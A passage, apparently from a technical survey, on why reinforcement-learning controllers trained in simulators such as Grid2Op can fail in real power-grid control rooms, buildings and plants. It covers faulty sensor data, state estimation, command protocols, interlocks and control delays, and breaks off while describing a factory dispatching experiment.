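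*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments with the building-management provider Trane Technologies, in which agents trained offline controlled the cooling of a university campus and of a mixed-use building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Compared with the existing control, the agents used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Cooling plants suit offline training because the objective is clear, the comfort and safety limits are explicit, and ordinary operation covers most of the conditions the agent will meet. Grid emergencies are harder to learn from logs because so few have been recorded.

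## Differences in the data the agent receives

A policy trained in a simulator with perfect physics can still fail in a control room, because it acts on data about the grid that have first passed through several devices and programs. In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), from the Dutch and French transmission operators and Delft University of Technology, point out that operators reach the physical network only through specific IT systems, and that anyone building an agent has to take those systems into account.

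### From the sensor to the policy

A meter in a substation measures the power flowing through a line, and a local device passes the reading to SCADA. To save bandwidth, many such devices report a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount. With a threshold of 1 MW, the flow on a line last reported at 40 MW can rise to 40.9 MW while the control room still shows 40. Readings from different meters also date from slightly different moments, so while a wind farm is ramping up, the measured flows into a substation may not match the flows out.

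*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes a Grid2Op dataset of 1,000 28-day scenarios that fix the load and generation at every five-minute step. The solver then computes every flow for the same instant. A policy trained this way can learn to treat a small rise in flow between two steps as an early sign of congestion, but live data may show no rise and then a jump.

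The reading then travels over a telecommunications link. If the link fails, SCADA typically keeps the last value and marks it as old. A simulator that never loses a reading doesn't need this mark, so the agent's input may not include it. Without it, the agent can't tell a frozen value from a steady flow.

Software in the control centre rejects impossible readings, such as 400 MW on a line that would melt at 200 MW, and the rejected values have to be replaced. Zero is a convenient replacement, but in the simulator a flow of zero usually means that the line is out of service, so a policy may respond as if it were.

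The remaining readings go to the state estimator. It looks for the state $x$ of the network (the voltages, from which all flows follow) that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\big(z_i - h_i(x)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter would show if the state were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error. Accurate meters therefore count for more.

Suppose line A brings 100 MW into the substation, line B takes 60 MW out, and the line to the town takes the other 40 MW, but its meter wrongly reads 20. That value is plausible, so it passes the range check. The three readings cannot all be right, because power in must equal power out. If the meters are equally accurate, the estimator spreads the discrepancy evenly and returns 93.3, 66.7 and 26.7 MW. One faulty meter has made all three values wrong, and because the three corrections are the same size, they don't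 show which meter is at fault. A second meter at the far end of the town's line, reading 40, would make it possible to identify the faulty reading, because the other readings agree only when that one is removed.

The simulator would have supplied 100, 60 and 40. If the town's line has a limit of 42 MW, the policy's input shows it at 63% of its limit when it is really at 95%. Researchers often imitate measurement error by adding independent random noise to each value, but that does not reproduce the pattern here, where a single fault shifts several neighbouring values together.

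Finally, interface code converts the estimates into the list of numbers that the neural network takes as input. It has to find each value by name, put it in the right position, and use the same units, sign convention and scaling as in training. In a simulator, the same program usually writes and reads the list, so both steps use the same format.

### Two descriptions of one network

The control room and the research simulator may also describe the network differently. A node-breaker model lists every section of busbar, every breaker and switch, and the position of every meter. A bus-branch model contains only buses and the lines and transformers between them. A bus is everything that closed switches currently join into one electrical point. According to *A High-Performance Energy Management System based on Evolving Graph* (2019), an EMS derives the bus-branch model from the node-breaker model.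 *A Convex Method of Generalized State Estimation using Circuit-theoretic Node-breaker Model* (2021) describes the program that does this, the network topology processor, which drops open switches, merges any two nodes that a closed switch connects, and reassigns the meters to the resulting buses.

*Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) notes that most estimation, simulation and optimisation studies start from the bus-branch model. The ISO New England study of voltage control, for instance, merged buses that only breakers separated. In its simplest form, the bus-branch model has one bus per substation. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), such a model can represent line switching but not the splitting of a substation, which requires the node-breaker model.

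A small invented grid shows how this can affect a policy. It has three substations, North, Middle and South, each with a line to the other two. Middle has two busbars joined by a breaker called the coupler. The line to North and a town connect to busbar 1, and the line to South and a wind farm connect to busbar 2. South's voltage is low because of heavy local demand. While the coupler is closed, Middle is one bus and the grid has three buses. When an operator opens the coupler, only its status changes in the node-breaker model, but the topology processor now produces four buses.

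| Position in the exported list | Coupler closed | Coupler open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, 101% | North, 101% |
| 2 | Middle, 99% | Middle busbar 1, 98% |
| 3 | South, 94% | Middle busbar 2, 100% |
| 4 | (none) | South, 94% |

The policy was trained with the coupler closed and takes three voltages, which it should keep between 95% and 105%. If the interface code passes on only the first three values, the policy receives 101, 98 and 100 and does nothing, although the omitted value, South, is still below 95%. It would be much safer for the code to check the length of the list and stop with an error. Adding a spare fourth input does not solve the problem, because that input was always empty in training and the network never learned to use it.

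Grid2Op avoids the changing length by listing the elements of each substation, such as lines, generators and loads, and recording which bus each one is on. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023), a substation is a single node if all its elements share a bus, and otherwise it splits. The number of elements stays the same in either case.

Busbar labels cause a subtler difficulty. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021), which describes the competition software, treats a bus as a mathematical concept with no proper physical counterpart, so swapping the labels "1" and "2" changes nothing electrically. Real busbars are distinct physical objects, and a maintenance crew may need busbar 1 de-energised, in which case operators would move everything to busbar 2. For a plain neural network, this is a different input from having everything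 on busbar 1, and possibly one it never saw in training. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that won the 2022 competition and that returns the grid to "all connections on bus 1" whenever the grid is safe. If this agent were connected to such a substation without accounting for the labels, it could order a series of switching operations that serve no electrical purpose and move connections onto a busbar where people are working.

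Some newer designs represent the grid as a graph instead of a fixed list. The RL agent in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) receives a graph that gains a node when a substation splits. *Flow-Aware GNN for Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Substation Breaker Optimization* (2025) models up to 1,000 individual breakers and uses a neural network to choose configurations in milliseconds, where an optimiser takes hours. Its tests used only synthetic grids. Graph neural networks don't depend on each element's position in a list, but Viebahn and colleagues caution that researchers still have to establish how well they perform across different topologies and grids.

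Neither kind of input helps if a switch status is wrong. If Middle's coupler opens but SCADA still shows it closed, the topology processor merges two buses that are no longer connected, and the estimator fits every reading to the wrong network. A bus-branch simulator cannot represent this error because it does not model switches. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* addresses such errors by adding artificial breakers to the bus-branch model wherever a status is in doubt.

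### Faults in live control rooms

NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 events in 2024 in which North American grid companies lost energy management system (EMS) functions, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend is downward. In ten of them, operators lost state estimation or real-time contingency analysis. NERC attributes these ten mainly to how companies model neighbouring grids, which they have done more extensively in recent years. If a neighbour adds a substation without telling anyone, the values received over the data link no longer match the points in the model. In another 27 events, operators completely lost monitoring or control. One of these occurred because staff misconfigured the network time when replacing a failed GPS clock.

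These failures are rare relative to the hours of operation. NERC puts EMS availability for 2020 to 2024 at 99.992%, with an average outage of 77 minutes, and none of the 2024 events caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. Still, EMS failures occur regularly. *Analysis and Risk Mitigations*, an earlier NERC document, refers to 521 events that companies reported between October 2013 and April 2019. Operators who lose their screens can telephone a substation, but an agent has only its inputs. The 231 reportable events of 2020 to 2024 each lasted more than half an hour, so the count omits shorter failures, which would still affect an agent that decides every five minutes.

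Errors in units and signs arise in the conversion step. Suppose training scaled each flow by subtracting 50 MW and dividing by 20 MW, so that 60 MW became 0.5. If the live system sends kilowatts, the same flow becomes 2,997.5, which is easy to catch. A reversed sign is harder to catch because the value stays in its normal range. If the simulator counts battery charging as positive and the live system counts discharging as positive, the policy's input shows the battery charging while it is discharging. Renaming a data point can cause similar errors if the interface finds values by their order, because every later value moves by one place.

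In an alarm flood, one fault sets off hundreds of alarms from relays, voltage limits and communication equipment within minutes. A simulator that computes only flows and voltages produces no alarms. If an agent's input holds only the latest twenty alarms, then during a flood it would mostly include consequences of the fault and might not include the alarm that identified it.

### What faulty data did to controllers

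The most direct measurement on a grid agent comes from Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They took an agent already trained for Grid2Op's 14-bus network and placed a program between it and the simulator to corrupt the agent's data without changing the simulated grid. At each step, the program had a set probability of picking one generation, load or line-flow value to corrupt. It replaced the value with zero one time in five and otherwise multiplied it by a random factor. Each fault lasted six steps (half an hour) on average, so a probability of 20% means roughly one faulty value at any time, and 100% means about six.

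At a 20% fault rate, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as with clean data. Survival and total reward stayed above 90% in most cases, except at the highest fault rate. The faults changed about 6 decisions per thousand steps at the 20% rate and 34 at 100%, and the new actions had almost nothing in common with the ones they replaced. The reward per action fell significantly because the agent acted more often to get the same result. In a control room, this would mean extra switching, which would wear the breakers and add work for whoever approves each action.

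The test's faults were independent of one another, which made it easier than a real control room, where a failed link would remove a whole substation's readings at once. But the test was harder in another way, because no state estimator processed the data before the agent received it, and a good one would have corrected some of the faults.

In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) found that sensor errors changed some of a controller's decisions but barely affected air quality, energy use or comfort. Saad Saoud simulated four buildings with five zones each and compared a controller using imperfect sensors with one that knew the true carbon dioxide concentration. Both increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million, a simple rule rather than a trained policy. They disagreed on 2.6% of decisions under normal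 conditions and on 7.0% when the sensors drifted eight times as fast.

Air in a room changes slowly, so the next decision corrects a wrong one before it has much effect. Unnecessary interventions also roughly balanced missed ones, and the drift was as likely to go up as down. Saad Saoud expects a constant bias to do more harm because it would push readings across the threshold in the same direction every time. Similarly, sensor noise barely affected the German congestion controller of Hoppe and colleagues, but a wrong grid model affected it more.

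The agent also receives forecasts. Fuxjäger and colleagues had their agent plan a day's switching on one forecast, then changed the wind output. In two tests they raised or lowered it by 10% across the grid, and in two others they raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than 75% of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with potentially disastrous overloads. These overloads, which matter most to a grid operator and which an average would hide, were more common and often larger than under the correct forecast.

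### An experiment that changes the input first

In most field trials the data, the commands and the timing all change at once, so nobody can say which caused a loss. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, the July 2026 benchmark for AI-controlled connected devices, separates real input from the rest. Its task is the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The equipment costs less than $400 apart from the computers, and the agent can play in three set-ups:

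- In the simulation, the agent receives the game's image directly, and the game waits for each action.
- In the real-input system, a camera films the screen and the agent receives the cropped picture. The game still waits, and software still passes on the actions.
- In the full real system, the game runs on a second computer at normal speed. The agent watches through the camera and acts through an electronic keyboard that holds each key for 116 milliseconds, about as long as a human typist.

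The researchers trained one agent in each set-up for 10 million steps with the same standard algorithm, a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the long-term value of each action. This took 0.3 days in simulation, 8.2 days with the camera and 19.1 days on the full system. They then scored 100 games per test as

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{average human's score} - \text{random player's score}},$$

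so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, and took the mean of the middle half of the results.

| Trained in | Tested in | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulation | 11.608 |
| Simulation | Real-input system | 0.006 |
| Simulation | Full real system | 0.021 |
| Real-input system | Real-input system | 0.651 |
| Full real system | Full real system | 0.494 |

The simulation-trained agent scored about 11.6 lower in the real set-ups than in simulation, with a gap of 11.602 for the real-input system and 11.587 for the full one. The camera alone accounts for the whole gap, even though its picture was only slightly blurred, dim and distorted, and a person could have played from it without trouble. The experiment cannot show how much the keyboard and the running clock would have added, because the agent was already playing almost at random with the camera. The size of the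 gap also mostly reflects how well the agent played in simulation. In the same two systems, it scored only 0.65 and 0.47 lower than agents trained on them.

The two agents trained on real input were not robust either. When the researchers moved the crop of the camera image up by five pixels, both agents' scores fell to about 0.02.

None of these numbers carries over to a power grid, because control-room agents mostly receive labelled quantities, not pictures, and have minutes instead of fractions of a second to act. The experiment also involved only one game, one algorithm and one agent per set-up, without any randomization in training. The five-pixel shift is the most relevant result because it resembles a renamed data point that moves every later value by one place. In both cases, the information is all there, but in positions where the network did not learn to find it. The design is also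 worth copying, since a grid company could measure the effect of the data separately by feeding an agent real EMS data while a simulator still carries out its commands.

### Preparing a policy for imperfect data

Recorded live data contain the gaps, delays and estimation errors of a particular control room. Viebahn and colleagues urge operators to start storing SCADA measurements, network models and security analyses now, so that future projects will have them. They suggest keeping the test data as close to reality as possible but enriching the training data, since real records are scarce. A small set of records may not cover the conditions an agent later meets. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent trained on about a month of winter data from a real building did not cool it as expected on a March afternoon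 much warmer than any in its records.

Live records can also be false. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), which reports a trial in homes, describes network faults that drop a command to a thermostat while the log lists it as carried out. An agent that keeps learning from this log would conclude that lowering the setpoint has no effect. The remedy was to read the setpoint back from the thermostat and learn only from changes that had actually happened.

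Engineers can instead corrupt the simulator's data on purpose. The program that Tjhay and colleagues used for testing would also work during training. To be realistic, the faults should match the control room's records of how often readings drop out, for how long, and which ones fail together. The most faithful method is to generate simulated meter readings, run the company's actual state estimator on them and give the agent the result, but this makes training much slower. A compromise is to train on approximate faults that are quick to generate and use the full method only for testing.

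Memory of past inputs lets a policy compensate for missing readings or detect a value that has been frozen too long, especially if the input includes each reading's age and quality mark. But memory also adds delay. When Saad Saoud's controller used the median of the last three readings, which should suppress noise, its disagreement with the fully informed controller rose from 2.6% to 6.3%. With one reading every 15 minutes, the median responds late whenever the concentration crosses the threshold. A trained network with memory might learn to filter less when conditions change quickly, but its training would need to include both noise and rapid change.

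A policy can also take no action when its data are implausible. Simple checks compare each value with its limits, its previous value and its neighbours, while more elaborate ones compare it with a model's prediction. Both kinds catch large errors but miss small ones. The building model in *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) reliably detected a degraded temperature sensor only once its noise exceeded ±2 °C. Saad Saoud's controller rejected jumps of more than 800 ppm, which made no practical difference when sensors drifted by a few ppm a day. Tighter limits would catch more faults but also reject more genuine readings, particularly in an emergency, when real values jump. Doing nothing has consequences if a line is overloaded, so an operator or a conventional controller needs to be ready to take over when the agent does not act.

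## Differences in how commands are carried out

When an agent in Grid2Op moves a line to another busbar, the line is on that busbar at the next step. A to-do note in Grid2Op's source code lists delayed actions as a feature to add, and Da and colleagues observe that actions take effect instantly in most simulators. In a control room, the same decision requires one or more commands. Several devices check each command before anything moves, and the equipment then takes seconds or minutes to respond. A command can fail at any stage, and an agent trained without these stages has had no practice handling such failures.

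### From one action to several operations

A switching policy usually outputs a number that identifies one action in a list, and interface code translates the number into commands. In the invented grid used earlier, the substation Middle has two busbars joined by a coupler. Suppose the coupler is open and the agent's chosen action is to move the town from busbar 1 to busbar 2. According to Grid2Op's *Action* documentation page, this takes one instruction containing the element's number and its new busbar.

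In a typical substation of this kind, the town's connection has two disconnectors, one to each busbar. Disconnectors are switches that cannot safely interrupt a large current. To keep the town supplied during the move, the control system has to go through a sequence:

1. Close the coupler, which brings both busbars to the same voltage.
2. Close the disconnector to busbar 2.
3. Open the disconnector to busbar 1, which is safe because the current now has another path.
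4. Open the coupler again.

While the coupler is closed, power can flow through Middle along paths that exist neither before nor after the move. This may overload a line in an intermediate state that Grid2Op never computes. The sequence can also stop halfway. If the disconnector to busbar 1 sticks, the coupler has to stay closed, leaving the grid in a configuration the agent did not choose. A bus split, which *RL2Grid* treats as activating a remote switch, can thus involve several interdependent operations.

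*Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) covers planning the path from one topology to another, and models substations in more detail. Each element has its own small bus, which connects to the two busbar sections through two mutually exclusive switches, and a switchable coupler links the sections. An agent trained on such a model would at least learn that some target configurations are hard to reach. The model still leaves out the moment when both of an element's switches are closed, but this omission makes no electrical difference while the coupler joins the busbars.

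In a process plant, the agent's output is more often a setpoint. A policy might produce a number between −1 and 1, which the interface code maps to a reactor temperature between 140 and 180 degrees, so 0.5 becomes 170. If the plant's engineers have capped the setpoint at 165, the distributed control system uses 165. It may also move the working setpoint by only one degree a minute, and the control loop needs more time to bring the reactor to each new value. Five minutes after the agent's decision, the temperature may have changed by three or four degrees, whereas a simple simulator would already show the full change.

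Grid2Op represents some of these differences for generators. The tutorial notebook *06 Redispatching Curtailment*, on nbviewer, distinguishes the change in output that the agent requested from the change that the simulator made after correcting the request. An agent that receives both numbers can learn that the actual change may differ from the one it requested.

Commands can also be absolute or relative, which matters when one is repeated. Grid2Op lets an agent either specify a busbar or order an element to change to the other busbar, and its documentation describes the two as equivalent. They are equivalent in the simulator because the agent has the starting position and every command arrives exactly once. On a live link, the reply can get lost and the agent may send the command again. Repeating "connect to busbar 2" does no harm, but repeating "change busbar" undoes the first command.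 Redispatching in Grid2Op is also relative, so two orders of +10 MW add up to +20 MW. Some real commands are relative too, such as the "up" and "down" steps for a transformer's voltage regulator. An agent that controls such equipment needs confirmation of whether its last step took effect before it sends another.

### Permissions and interlocks

Four industrial interfaces carry most of the commands discussed here. OPC UA is common in process plants, and IEC 61850 is a family of standards for communication within and around substations. IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104) and DNP3 connect control centres to substations. The four differ in what an agent can command and in what it can learn about the result. *A Mini Review on the utilization of Reinforcement Learning with OPC UA* (Schindler, Uray and Huber, 2023) found that RL lacked the standardised interfaces that would let engineers deploy it in industry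 with reasonably low effort. Engineers therefore tend to write separate translation code for each project, with its own assumptions about refusals and errors.

The first check on a command is whether its sender currently has control of the equipment. IEC 61850 distinguishes four levels of control: the equipment itself, the bay (one circuit in the substation), the whole station, and remote control centres. Each command carries a number for its origin, such as 3 for an operator in a control centre and 6 for an automatic program there. *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) reports tests of these checks on a substation controller. Corna and Oliveira work for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes such controllers.

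When the bay level had control, the device carried out commands from there and blocked every command from the station and the control centre, returning the reason "blocked by hierarchy". It rejected a command from an unidentified sender with a different reason, lack of access authority. In another test, turning a physical key in the substation yard made the device block the operators and programs at all three higher levels. Technicians use such a key so that nobody can operate a switch remotely while they work on it.

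The device treated operators and programs at the same level alike, so an agent in the control centre would have the same authority as the operators there and would lose it when they did. The origin number still matters for the records. If an agent sends its commands through the operators' SCADA connection, the commands may carry the number 3, and anyone investigating an incident would then attribute them to a person.

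IEC 104 can indicate which station sent a command, although Corna and Oliveira write that it does not indicate where a command came from. *Description and analysis of IEC 104 Protocol* (Matoušek, 2017) describes an optional originator address, which systems with several controlling stations need so that confirmations return to the right one. The address does not by itself show whether a person or a program issued the command, but a grid company could give its agent a separate address. DNP3 offers less detail about permissions. GE's manual for a family of protection relays describes a "local" flag, which the relay sets when some or all of its outputs cannot be controlled remotely, but the flag does not identify which ones.

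A command that passes the permission check must then pass the interlocks, which are rules that block it because of the state of other equipment. An interlock would stop the coupler at Middle from opening while the town is connected to both busbars, because the disconnectors would then have to carry the current between the busbars. A related check, the synchrocheck, lets a breaker close only if the voltages on its two sides match closely enough. ManualsLib's *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC*, a relay manual, lists both checks among the reasons for refusing a command, along with another command already being in progress and another client having reserved the switch.

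The right response to a refused command depends on why it was refused. If another command is in progress, the agent can wait for it to finish. If a synchrocheck failed, something elsewhere in the grid may have to change first. If the switching hierarchy blocked the command, repeating it achieves nothing until someone hands back control. In Grid2Op, an agent that chooses an illegal action sees that nothing changed, as it could after a legal but useless action, so training there does little to teach a policy to tell refusals apart.

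One way to avoid refusals is to remove inadmissible actions from the agent's list before it chooses. Da and colleagues describe such filters, called action shields, which reject or modify an action that breaks a constraint. The filter needs up-to-date information about tags, keys and interlocks, some of which may not reach the control centre. It also makes the agent take actions it rarely took in training. If the policy gives one action a probability of 95% and the filter removes it, the decision depends on how the policy ranked the actions that share the remaining 5%, and training may have done little to get that ranking right. Blocking actions at random during training would give the agent practice with its second choices.

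### What a confirmation confirms

Operating a switch over IEC 61850 can take a whole exchange of messages. The documentation of the control software WinCC OA, WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, notes that a client cannot move a switch just by writing the desired position. In the most careful mode, known as select-before-operate with enhanced security, a successful command to close a breaker runs as follows, according to a sequence in ManualsLib's *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC*:

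1. The client selects the breaker, and the relay checks whether it can reserve it.
2. The relay confirms the selection.
3. The client sends the operate command, and the relay acknowledges it.
4. The relay reports that the breaker is in an intermediate position, and then that it is closed.
5. The relay reports that the command has ended and releases the reservation.

The reservation prevents two clients from operating the same switch at once, which the simpler direct mode cannot do. But if the agent is slow while it holds a reservation, an operator who tries to use the same switch may be refused. In DNP3, selecting an output arms it without activating it, as Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* explains. If the operate message arrives after the device's timer has run out, the device refuses it, according to Inductive Automation's *system dnp3*. An agent should therefore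 finish its reasoning before it selects anything.

A device can reply positively to a command before any equipment has moved. In DNP3, "success" can mean that the device has accepted, started or only queued the command, according to the documentation for the *dnp3 1.6.0* software library on Docs.rs. The agent must wait for a later position report to learn whether the breaker opened. In IEC 104, the substation first confirms or rejects the command, then sends separate messages to report that the command has ended and to give the new position. In the exchanges that Matoušek analysed, the position came last. IEC 104 also has no transaction number, so the software must match replies to commands by address and type. If an agent sends the same command twice in quick succession, it may not be able to tell which one a reply belongs to.

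A switch may not be ready for another command even after it has correctly reported its position. NettedAutomation's *What is "Control with Enhanced Security"?* (2015) gives the example of a spring-driven breaker, which opens at once and reports its new position but accepts no new command until its spring has recharged. With enhanced security, the device holds back the "command ended" message until it is ready. Grid2Op's waiting period between actions on the same element has a similar effect, but it lasts a set number of steps, whereas the time a real breaker needs depends on its mechanism.

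Failures can also be partial. The REL650 manual lists separate failure reasons for a switch that did not start moving, one that stopped in an intermediate position and one that returned to where it started. ManualsLib's pages from the same manual also include the relay aborting an action because it has lost its connection with the client. An agent that assumes every failed command changed nothing would be wrong about a disconnector stuck halfway, which may need urgent attention from a technician.

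In OPC UA, one call can write many values, which raises a different problem. OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write*, part of the official specification, allows a server to write some of the values and fail to write others. The server may process them in any order, and the client is responsible for undoing a partial change. Suppose an agent raises a reactor's feed and coolant flow together, and the server accepts the feed change but refuses the coolant change because another program has control of the coolant. The reactor heats up, although both changes together would have been safe. An agent trained in Grid2Op has learned the opposite rule, because one illegal part of an action can make that simulator discard the whole action. In a plant, it is safer to raise the coolant first in a separate call, check the flow, and only then raise the feed.

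The specification also has different status codes for a successful write, depending on what happened to the value. If the server can verify that the value reached the device, it reports unconditional success. If the value has reached only an intermediate system, the server should return a code that marks the write as unverified. Another code, listed in OPC Foundation's *7.38.2 Common StatusCodes*, means that the server accepted the value but limited it, as with the setpoint of 170 degrees that became 165. OPC Foundation's *7.38.1 General* requires clients to always check the code before they use a result. Interface software that reduces these codes to "worked" or "failed" discards information the agent could use. Even with the full codes, the agent can tell only from measurements whether the reactor's temperature followed the setpoint.

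If a command gets no reply, the agent cannot tell whether the command was lost, the device rejected it, or only the reply was lost. As with the thermostats in the home-heating trial, the agent can check by reading back the position or setpoint, but this adds to the delay between a decision and its effect.

### What delay does to a good controller

A delay can turn the best controller in the simulator into an unstable one on the live system. Let $x(t)$ be an error at step $t$, such as the number of degrees by which a reactor is too hot. At each step, the controller removes a fraction $k$ of the error it observes. If the observation is $d$ steps old, the error develops as

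$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d).$$

The error dies out only if $k$ is positive and below

$$2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right),$$

which is 2 without delay, 1 with one step of delay and 0.618 with two.

To derive the limit, try a solution of the form $x(t) = z^t$, which requires $k = z^d(1-z)$. The error shrinks if every such $z$ has an absolute value below 1. As $k$ rises from zero, the system stops being stable when some $z$ reaches an absolute value of exactly 1, so that $z = e^{i\omega}$, a steady oscillation. Then

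$$k = 2\sin(\omega/2)\; e^{\,i\left[\omega(d+1/2)-\pi/2\right]}.$$

Since $k$ is real and positive, the exponent must be zero or a full turn. The smallest positive solution is $\omega = \pi/(2d+1)$, and substituting it gives the limit.

An agent trained without delay would learn $k = 1$, because that removes the whole error in one step. The table shows how this controller behaves after an error of 1 appears at step 0, with no error before that.

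| Step | No delay | One step of delay | Two steps of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

With one step of delay, the error reaches zero at step 2, but the controller still acts on the value from step 1 and overshoots. The error then oscillates indefinitely, repeating every six steps. With two steps of delay, each overshoot is larger than the one before. On real equipment, the overshoots would stop growing when a valve reached its limit or the safety system intervened.

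A more cautious controller tolerates more delay but reacts more slowly. With $k = 0.3$, the error dies out for delays of up to four steps, but even without delay the controller needs seven steps to remove 90% of the error. Training in a simulator without delay gives an agent no reason to react this slowly.

Agents that switch lines or redispatch generators can make the same mistake in a less regular form. For example, an agent orders a generator to reduce its output by 10 MW to relieve an overloaded line, then orders another 10 MW reduction at the next step because the first has not yet appeared in its data. Whether this happens depends on how long the delay is relative to the time between the agent's decisions. A three-second delay hardly matters to an agent that decides every five minutes, but it spans several steps for an agent that decides every second.

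### Adding recent actions to the input

The agent in this example overreacts because its input contains the old error but not the corrections it has already sent, so the standard remedy is to add them. For a delay of $d$ steps, *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes an input made up of the newest state the agent has seen, $s(t-d)$, and the $d$ actions it has chosen from that step on, $u(t-d)$ to $u(t-1)$. This restores the Markov property, the assumption behind standard RL that the input contains everything needed to predict what comes next. Engineers can then train with ordinary algorithms, and the best policy for the extended input is also the best policy for the delayed system.

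In the reactor example, the action $u(t)$ is the correction that the agent sends at step $t$. The agent can estimate the present error by subtracting the corrections that its data do not yet show:

$$\hat{x}(t) = x(t-d) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} u(t-i).$$

The agent can estimate the current error by taking the error in its delayed data and subtracting any corrections it has sent that the data do not yet reflect. It then sends a correction equal to this estimate. With one step of delay, the agent first sees the error of 1 at step 1 and corrects it, so the true error is zero at step 2. At step 2 its data still show an error of 1, but it subtracts the correction it has just sent and does nothing, so the error stays at zero. With two steps of delay, the same method removes the error at step 3. The agent still has to wait for the information to arrive, but it no longer overshoots. A neural network is not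 given this formula and has to learn something equivalent, which it can do only if the simulator has a similar delay.

*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) explains that a constant delay has the same effect whether the measurements or the commands are late, so engineers can add the two delays together. Delays in a control room vary, however. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) shows that the agent's input must then contain at least as many past actions as there are time steps in the longest possible combined delay. Only some of those actions will already have taken effect, so the agent also benefits from knowing how old its data are.

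Adding recent actions to the input gives the agent a larger problem to learn. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the delay. With 200 switching actions and a delay of three steps, each state of the grid can occur with eight million sequences of recent actions. A neural network doesn't need to see them all, since most sequences have similar effects, but training takes longer. Da and colleagues describe methods that avoid the larger input, such as using a learned model to predict the present state from the delayed one and the actions sent since. They also cite early work in which random delays during training made policies more robust in reality.

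All these methods normally assume that the equipment carries out every command the agent sends. If a valve controller refuses the correction at step 1, the agent still subtracts it at step 2 and does nothing. It tries again only at step 3, when its data show that the error persisted. Passing the refusal to the agent would let it respond one step earlier, and would save more time when delays are longer. The list of recent actions should therefore record what the control system accepted and changed, as well as what the agent requested.

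### Decisions that go out of date

An agent can allow for its own pending commands, but it cannot predict that a technician will turn a key in a substation yard while it is deciding. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) addresses this problem in factories, where the agent decides which waiting job a machine should take next. Reports about machines, materials and orders come from several computer systems and arrive late or in the wrong sequence. Hoss and Klarmann argue that most research tries to make the policy robust to such mismatches without defining when a decision is valid or what happened to it afterwards.

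One proposal is a layer of software between the policy and the factory's systems, which would work with any policy. The layer continuously collects incoming reports in a cache. When a machine becomes free, it copies the cache into a frozen snapshot, $s_k$, and the policy bases its decision only on that snapshot. Without it, some inputs could change while the policy was still computing, and the decision would rest on a mix of old and new data that didn't match the factory's state at any single moment.

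The layer also draws up the list of jobs from which the policy may choose:

$$J_k^{cand} = J_k^{phys} \cap J_k^{sys}.$$

The set $J_k^{phys}$ contains the jobs that the machine could physically start, and $J_k^{sys}$ contains those that the factory's administrative systems permit. A job must be in both sets to be listed. A job whose parts are beside the machine is left off the list if the quality department has put it on hold, and so is a job that has its release papers but not its parts. An action in a control room must pass the same two tests to be admissible.

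The snapshot can go out of date before the machine starts the job, so the layer monitors incoming reports until it commits the decision. If a critical report arrives, such as a new hold on the chosen job, the layer discards the decision, takes a fresh snapshot and queries the policy again. In a busy factory, new reports could keep cancelling decisions indefinitely. Hoss and Klarmann suggest limiting the policy's computing time, restricting which reports can cancel a decision, and falling back on a simple rule or a human operator.

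After each decision, the layer stores a record with four parts,

$$D_k = \langle a_k^{intent},\, x_k^{sys},\, x_k^{phys},\, u_k \rangle,$$

which are the policy's intended action, the response of the administrative systems, the physical outcome and any human intervention. If a job fails to start and the obstacle was already in the snapshot, Hoss and Klarmann attribute the failure to the policy. If the obstacle existed but had not yet reached the snapshot, the cause was late or missing data. A log that contains only "failed" would mix the two cases, and an engineer might retrain a policy that had made the best decision its data allowed.

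The researchers tested the layer in a simulation of one machine. Jobs arrived every 5.5 to 10.5 time units and took 3 to 8 units to process. The simulation added temporary administrative blocks (14% probability), physical faults (10%) and human overrides (7%). The decision window, from reading the state to committing the action, lasted 0.85 units. The researchers varied the observation lag, the time before a change became visible to the scheduler. They tested two simple rules, earliest due date first and shortest processing time first, each with and without the layer. They ran each condition 50 times for 2,000 time units.

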